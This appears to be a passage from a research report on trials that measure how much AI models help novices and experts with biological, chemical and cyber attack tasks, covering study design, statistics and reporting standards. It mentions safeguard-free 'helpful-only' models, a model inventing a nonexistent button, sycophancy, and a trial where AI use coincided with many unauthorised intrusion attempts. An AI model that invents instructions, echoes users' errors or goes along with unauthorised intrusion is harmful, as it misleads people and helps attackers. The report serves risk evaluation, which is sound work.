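### Whether better models make training matter less

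According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 avoid several serious errors that mid-2025 models made. The older models were also much less reliable when people wrote low-quality prompts. So a participant's poor prompting and a model's poor advice are linked causes of failure, because a vague question that gets a wrong answer from one model may get a right answer from a later one.

This suggests that better models could make training less important. Suppose a newer model raises success to 28% for untrained people and 31% for trained people, while the control groups stay at 10% and 12%. Uplift is then 18 points without training and 19 with it, so a trial that skipped the course would understate uplift by only one point. A developer who tested only untrained people would see uplift rise from 5 points with the older model to 18 with the newer one, even though uplift for trained people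 rose by only 6 points.

Newer models could also widen the gap between trained and untrained participants. They can do longer and more complicated work, which may help someone who knows how to delegate it more than someone who only asks questions. If success rates with the newer model were 20% without training and 45% with it, uplift would be 10 points without training and 33 with it.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage of training shrinks over time, though it comes from a law school. *Generative AI in Legal Education* describes a two-year teaching experiment in which structured training in AI gave students a clear advantage in the first year and a smaller one in the second. The report attributes this to students' growing familiarity with AI. ChatGPT also improved while people were getting used to it, so better models may have contributed.

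Some user errors are harder for a model to overcome than bad wording. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that when people's mistakes spread into an AI's answers, the AI's feedback and people's final performance got worse. Teaching people about AI and prompting made the AI less likely to copy their wrong answers directly, but it didn't stop their mistakes from spreading. A novice who confidently tells the model something wrong may therefore benefit more from a model that is more willing to disagree than from another hour of training.

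Researchers could test whether training matters less with better models by randomly assigning people to an older or a newer model, and to training or no training. If it does, the gap between trained and untrained people should be smaller with the newer model. All four groups would have AI, so researchers wouldn't need to find people willing to work without it, but they also couldn't measure total uplift. The experiment could show whether last year's decision about training still makes sense.

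### The Los Alamos pilot

Watching people work can reveal problems that transcripts miss. In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their ten participants apart and had observers with them throughout, partly for safety. The five people with ChatGPT o1 typed their questions at a terminal, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode.

The paper's text is unclear about the control group's total, but the results for individual participants show that three of the five finished within two attempts, compared with four of the five who had ChatGPT. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for two people in the control group and three in the ChatGPT group. These one-person differences are weak evidence, and so is the larger gap on the first attempt, when three people succeeded with ChatGPT and one without. If ChatGPT made no difference, its group would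 get at least three of the four first-attempt successes by chance about one time in four.

#### Problems with the interface

The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and speak, because they thought beginners would find this easier than text. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading instructions. Some complained that it interrupted with too many questions, disliked its voice or had trouble pointing the camera at their work. It also told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, which happened often enough that the researchers named this the "red-button" problem.

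Switching to o1 seemed to solve these problems, but people said they lost time reading its answers, which were often too detailed.

A designer could easily mistake any of these problems for a limit on what the model knows. A trial with the talking version might have found little uplift because people were struggling with a camera. Training could help with some of these problems, for example by teaching people to ask for shorter answers. It wouldn't help much with an invented button, since a beginner can't know which details are wrong.

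In the pilot, a specialist could also help people who got stuck write another prompt, without explicitly leading them to the next step. This kept everyone moving through the procedure, so the researchers could see more of it. But it also meant that people with ChatGPT had a prompting coach as well as a model, while the control group had no chatbot to be coached on. The help may also have made the procedure look easier than it was, as Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge.

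#### Describing behaviour or testing significance

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from this experience that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and watch closely how people use the AI. They think these observations should count as much as the success rates, and that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

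A pilot with ten people can't provide a useful estimate of uplift, but it can show that a model describes buttons that don't exist. Developers and designers of later trials can act on that kind of detail. The transcript analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a good example on a larger scale, because it changed the likely explanation of the Active Site result without changing the success rates.

The argument is less convincing for larger trials. Variation between people is a reason to assign them at random and recruit more of them. Researchers can then use statistics to estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance. Developers also make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on stronger protections. Even detailed observations of people using AI can't show whether they would have done just as well without it.

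Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb for sample size, which is 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people in the treatment group. They say a group of that size would suit a search for successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up isn't the chance of succeeding, and even if each person had a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 would produce no successes 37% of the time.

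Their suggestion for testing new models is more practical: run one or a few large studies, find exactly where AI helps people, and turn those moments into a benchmark that developers can run on every later model. The fragment selection step from the Active Site trial would be a good candidate because it has a known answer and needs no laboratory. The benchmark could include the prompts participants wrote, even the vague ones, so that a model wouldn't score well just because an expert had asked the questions.

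## From measured uplift to a claim about marginal risk

Two papers from February 2026 examined whether mid-2025 models help novices with biology. Zhang and colleagues reported a ratio of 4.16, and Hong and colleagues reported no significant effect. These results could both be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other, because the trials used different tasks, conditions and reporting scales.

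### The main trials side by side

Two other 2026 trials help with the comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes Amazon's trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity trial with 40 penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

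| Trial | Control | Model version | Working time | AI training or experience | Task | Result, with AI against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 50 experts | Internet | Research-only GPT-4 | Up to 5 hours | Few used LLMs daily | Written answers on threat creation | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy, not significant |
| RAND, 12 teams | Internet | Two LLMs, safeguards on | Up to 80 hours each, over 7 weeks | Varied by team | Attack plans | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9, not significant |
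| Los Alamos, 10 novices | Internet | ChatGPT o1 | Two attempts of about 3 days | Help with prompts during the task | Laboratory procedure | 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | Internet, with AI and posting blocked | Mid-2025 models, classifiers off | 156 hours over 8 weeks | Four-hour course for everyone | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, not significant |
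| Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices | Internet without AI summaries | Several public models, safeguards on | Mostly 90 minutes a question | Some had practised prompting | Biology problems on a computer | About 17% against 5% |
| Anthropic, 18 biologists with PhDs | Internet | Helpful-only Mythos Preview | 16 hours | – | Written virology protocol | 4.3 critical failures against about 11.6 |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 527 non-experts | Search engine | Pre-release model, safeguards not stated | 6 hours, plus 4 for some | Training not stated | Attack plans | "Material" uplift in the radiological field only |
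| Yu and colleagues, 40 experienced testers | No LLMs, web access not stated | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code | 8 hours | Training not stated | Breaking into a test network | 65% against 15% reached the internal network |

Every control group in the table worked without AI, so none of the results shows what a new model adds to existing AI.

The last column can't be used as a ranking, because one trial can give several correct figures. In the cybersecurity trial, rates of 65% and 15% give a difference of 50 percentage points, a risk ratio of 4.3 and an odds ratio of 10.5. The trial's average scores give a ratio of 2.5.

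Amazon's result depends on an unusually strict rule. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and covered at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear in two comparisons: plans written with the model against plans other people wrote without it, and the same people's plans before and after they revised them with the model. The other three fields could therefore have had smaller gains that didn't meet the rule.

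The before-and-after comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of extra time. People spent six hours writing a plan with a search engine, then four hours improving it with the model. Nobody spent the extra four hours revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional work.

### Why one trial found 4.16 and another found nothing significant

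The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while Hong and colleagues mostly report risk ratios. If p₀ is the control group's success rate, the conversion is:

**Risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)**

With a control rate of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 becomes a risk ratio of about 3.6, and its interval becomes roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial is 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the results are further apart than chance would usually produce but closer than the headlines suggest. (The conversion is approximate, because the odds ratio comes from a statistical model covering many tasks with different success rates.)

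Another reason the laboratory study found no significant effect is that few participants succeeded. Only nine of the 153 completed the core tasks, whereas the computer study had hundreds of answers to compare.

Three of the four design choices would, if anything, have made uplift larger in the laboratory study. Its control group faced tighter restrictions, its models had their safety classifiers turned off, and all participants took a course on using LLMs.

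Prior AI experience doesn't clearly explain the gap either. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of LLMs on cell culture depended on participants' prior LLM use. They found no significant evidence that it did (P = 0.12), but a trial of this size could easily miss such a difference.

Working time is a more plausible explanation, because eight weeks gave the control group far longer to catch up than 90 minutes would. In cell culture, more than half of the control group eventually succeeded and the LLM group succeeded sooner, which fits this explanation. The results on the three core tasks fit it less well, because hardly anyone in the control group had completed them by the end.

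The remaining candidate is the task, perhaps because chatbots can supply knowledge but not manual skill. That limit alone would shrink the difference between the two groups' success rates but leave their ratio unchanged. Suppose 20% of the control group and 68% of the AI group work out a correct plan, and a quarter of those people in each group can carry it out. Then 5% and 17% succeed. The difference falls from 48 percentage points to 12, but the ratio stays at 3.4.

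The ratio would fall towards 1 only if the AI gave less useful help with laboratory work or the control group found the same help elsewhere. There is some evidence for both. The transcripts contain a lot of bad advice about choosing DNA fragments, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Whether a task is done on a computer or in a laboratory doesn't fully predict uplift, either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI group scored 5.4 times as high as the control group on the Virology Capabilities Test but only 0.92 times as high on Long-Form Virology, though both were computer tasks. Choosing DNA fragments is also desk work, yet many people with LLMs did it incorrectly.

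Comparing the papers can't settle how much each factor contributed, because researchers randomly assigned access to AI within each trial but didn't randomly assign people to the trials. Most answers in the computer study came from ten people with backgrounds mainly in the humanities and social sciences, while half of the laboratory participants studied biology. The trials also differed in their tasks, hours, models, training and marking. To separate these factors, researchers would have to recruit one pool of people and randomly assign them to a written or a laboratory version of the same procedure, with or without AI.

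### A cybersecurity trial

Yu and colleagues paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an LLM. Everyone then had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical copies of a test network. The control group couldn't use any LLM, and the researchers recorded the screen of every machine used for the test.

The AI group averaged 65.95 points for the weaknesses they demonstrated, compared with 26.75 for the control group. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen people with AI and three without it got into the internal network, which isn't directly reachable from outside. But someone working without AI had the highest individual score, 158.

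An agent running the same model alone scored 76, higher than the average for people using it, but never reached the internal network. The choice of outcome can therefore change the conclusion, since people seem to add nothing to the model when measured by points but a lot when measured by how far they got. This was a single run, so another might have gone differently.

AI also made people more likely to test systems without permission. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did this at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. The AI group made 505 such attempts and the control group made eight, although four people accounted for 87% of the AI group's attempts. A trial that recorded only whether people succeeded would have missed this effect.

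The result is evidence about experienced people using a cooperative model. Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it could support authorised testing without frequent interruptions from safeguards. Because the trial used only one network and one model, it can't show how far the result extends to other targets. It also provides little evidence about novices.

AI may have helped more here than in the biology laboratory because it could do much of the work itself. The testers largely left the technical execution to the model and stepped in to redirect or restrain it. A laboratory novice must carry out each step by hand. This supports the idea that the task matters, but the trials being compared again differed in their participants and models.

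Some cybersecurity studies involve people and AI without measuring uplift. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants watched a two-minute training video and then worked with an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest. The researchers also ran AI agents alone on the same problems. That comparison can show how much people add to AI's performance, but measuring uplift would require a group of people working without AI.

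### From uplift to added harm

The harm that an AI system adds depends not only on uplift but also on how many people attempt an attack and how much harm each success causes:

**Added harm = N₁ × p₁ × H₁ − N₀ × p₀ × H₀**

N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm per success. The subscript 1 refers to a world with the new system, and 0 to the same world without it. If the system changes only the chance of success, the formula simplifies to N × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

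A difference in success rates is a better guide to risk than a ratio. If AI raises success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it triples the rate but adds only 0.2 percentage points, or two successes per 1,000 attempts. If it raises success from 50% to 55%, it multiplies the rate by only 1.1 but adds 5 points, or 50 successes per 1,000 attempts. The smaller difference can still matter more if each success causes much more harm. If each success in the first case caused 100 times as much harm as one in the second, the first increase would add four times as much harm in total.

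No trial could realistically measure the first increase directly, because the earlier sample-size formula gives about 7,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers therefore test single steps or easier substitutes, and someone then has to work out what the result implies for a whole attack.

Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the others. The whole attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. If AI raises the chance of success at one step to 30%, a trial of that step would measure an uplift of 20 percentage points, but the whole attack would succeed only 0.3% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 30% at all three steps, the attack would succeed 2.7% of the time, 27 times as often as without AI.

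Multiplying the success rates for separate steps can give badly wrong estimates, because people who succeed at one step are often more likely to succeed at the next. In the laboratory trial, the control group's success rates for the three core tasks were 55%, 18% and 12%. These multiply to about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. Multiplying each group's rates also suggests that LLMs made success about 1.6 times as likely, but the observed ratio was 0.79. Few people completed all three tasks, but measuring the whole sequence is still better than assuming that its steps are independent.

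How "success" is defined matters just as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* uses a database of past plots. Of 387 chemical plots in which a release was apparently intended, 214 (55%) led to one, but only 11 (3%) caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to a release and none caused that many casualties. Applying an uplift figure to the chance of release instead of the chance of mass casualties could overstate the added harm many times over.

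Amazon used these historical rates as thresholds for judging plans written with its model. Three of the 42 radiological plots (7%) led to a release, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The estimates for the new plans were also uncertain. Technical experts gave biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, while experts in terrorist operations gave them 25%. Amazon used the lower figure, which makes sense if a plot needs both the science and the logistics to work. Even so, the gap between the two groups' estimates is larger than many of the uplifts that trials are designed to detect.

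A high chance of success doesn't by itself show that the AI caused it, either. Amazon's framework therefore has a separate test for uplift.

Trials can't estimate how many people would attempt harm in the real world, because researchers recruit and pay participants to try. Suppose ten people a year would attempt something harmful, each with a 10% chance of success, so that one succeeds on average. A new AI system raises the chance to 15% and leads ten more people to try, so that three succeed on average. The 5-point uplift measured in a trial accounts for 0.5 of the two extra successes, and the other 1.5 come from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

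The number of attempts could also fall, for instance if people who rely on an AI company's servers worry that the company will report them. Estimating these effects requires evidence about people's intentions and behaviour outside the trial. Without that evidence, an uplift result can support a claim about how often attempts succeed, but not a complete estimate of marginal risk.

### Why corrections can't simply be added

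A reader might try to correct a published figure for each condition that seems unrealistic, adding a few points because the safeguards were on, a few for lack of training and a few for a short deadline. This doesn't work if the size of each correction depends on the others. In this invented example, each figure is an uplift in percentage points:

| Model and users | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|
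| Safeguarded model, untrained users | 2 | 3 |
| Safeguarded model, trained users | 3 | 4 |
| Helpful-only model, untrained users | 8 | 10 |
| Helpful-only model, trained users | 18 | 30 |

Uplift is 2 points for untrained users with one day and a safeguarded model. Made separately, training the users adds 1 point, giving them more time adds 1, and removing the safeguards adds 6. Adding these three corrections to the original 2 points gives 10, but the actual uplift with all three changes is 30.

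Training participants matters little when the model refuses the important requests, because a well-written question then gets no more help than a clumsy one. Extra time is more useful to people who know how to use it. In the cybersecurity trial, one participant stopped after accepting the model's answer that no options were left. Another got a similar answer, told the model to keep looking, and eventually reached the internal network. More time would not have helped the participant who stopped. Two cases can only illustrate this mechanism, but it is plausible.

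Corrections can also overlap. If a better model can handle vague questions, adding its effect to the effect of training participants to ask clearer ones would count some of the same gain twice. A correction for a short deadline may even need to be negative, if the control group would catch up given more time.

The effect of the control group's resources also depends on how much time participants have. Access to a university library makes little difference in an hour, but could make a large difference in two months.

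Testing every combination is rarely practical. With two options for each of the four choices, a full experiment would need eight groups with AI, to cover the combinations of model version, time and training, and eight without it, to cover the combinations of control resources, time and training. Even at 75 people per group, those 16 groups would require 1,200 people. Most readers will do better to look for a trial whose conditions resemble the situation they care about, and to treat any adjustment as a guess.

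### Do novice trials test the wrong people?

Critics of novice trials argue that people with some expertise are more dangerous. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a biodefence researcher. A trained person may lack only one piece of knowledge, which an AI system could supply. Trained people also ask better questions and notice more mistakes, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do, and a developer that waits for a novice trial to show uplift could act too late.

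One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If 100 novices attempt an attack and AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it adds 0.2 successes on average, the same as raising one expert's chance from 20% to 40%. Which group matters more therefore depends on how many people in each would try, how much AI helps them and how much harm they could do. Uplift trials measure only how much AI helps.

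*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives another reason for focusing on people with little training. It argues that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model newly enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a credible threat. Experts can already plan or carry out attacks, so testing them wouldn't show this. Amazon also excluded complete beginners in most fields, because they couldn't act on a model's instructions. Its biology participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject.

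This is a good reason to recruit novices when a threshold mentions novices, as OpenAI's "High" threshold does. The paper's further claim, that including experts would inflate the measured effect, is weaker. Random assignment would put experts in both groups, so their existing knowledge would raise the control group's results too. Experts can also benefit from AI. Anthropic's PhD-level biologists made far fewer critical errors in their protocols with Mythos Preview, and the experienced testers in the cybersecurity trial did much better with AI.

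The evidence doesn't yet show that experts always benefit first. In OpenAI's study, experts gained more than students, but the experts also used a version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it was most useful in the areas a user knew least about.

A good test of experts would have to account for how much they differ from one another. Researchers could do this by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Random order keeps practice from always favouring the AI, a problem that Amazon's fixed order didn't prevent. The tasks would need to differ enough that experts who used AI first couldn't reuse what it had taught them on the second task.

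A novice trial still tests a specific and important threat, but finding no significant uplift for novices does not rule out significant risk from other people. The two laboratory trials in the table both recruited novices, so they can't show how much AI would help someone who already has good laboratory skills.

### What a report should include

Two sets of recommendations cover most of what a reader needs. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies and expanded their STREAM standard, which otherwise covers benchmarks, to include provisional advice on reporting such studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts practices from medicine, psychology and other fields into 33 guidelines. Researchers have not yet tested whether following them improves studies of AI, but most are based on long experience in those other fields.

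One of the guidelines recommends a significance threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. This stricter threshold could cause trouble in safety research because a trial needs about 70% more people to keep the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. If developers keep their trials the same size, they will miss real uplift more often. The guideline also advises reporting exact P values and treating evidence as a matter of degree, which is more useful for safety research.

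Combining the two sources gives a checklist for the report of an uplift trial. It should state:

- who took part, how the researchers recruited them, what "novice" or "expert" meant, and how much they had used AI before;
- what the task was, why the researchers chose it, whether specialists helped design it, and how it differs from the real threat;
- what the control group could use, how the researchers kept AI out, and any known breaches;
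- which exact model version the treatment group had, which safeguards were active, what tools came with it, and whether anything changed during the trial;
- how many hours people had, over how many days;
- what AI training people received, who received it, and whether it came before random assignment;
- which main outcome and analysis the researchers registered in advance, and any later changes;
- how many people each group started with, lost and included in the analysis;
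- both groups' raw results, the difference between them with its confidence interval, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect;
- who graded the work, and whether they knew who had used AI;
- who paid for the trial, and whether the model's developer supplied money or access.

Some details of the task may be too dangerous to publish. For evaluations in general, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. The control group's resources, the working time and the participants' AI training will rarely need to be kept secret.

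The *Principles and Guidelines* template for stating a result can be extended to include all of these choices. For the main result of the Active Site trial, it would read:

One experiment assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 LLMs for laboratory work. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and all had taken a four-hour course on LLMs. The models' safety classifiers were off, but their refusal training was intact. The control group was blocked from using AI and posting online, though four of its members admitted some AI use. Within 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, 5.2% of the LLM group completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). Applying this result to other people, models, tasks or working times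 requires further evidence.
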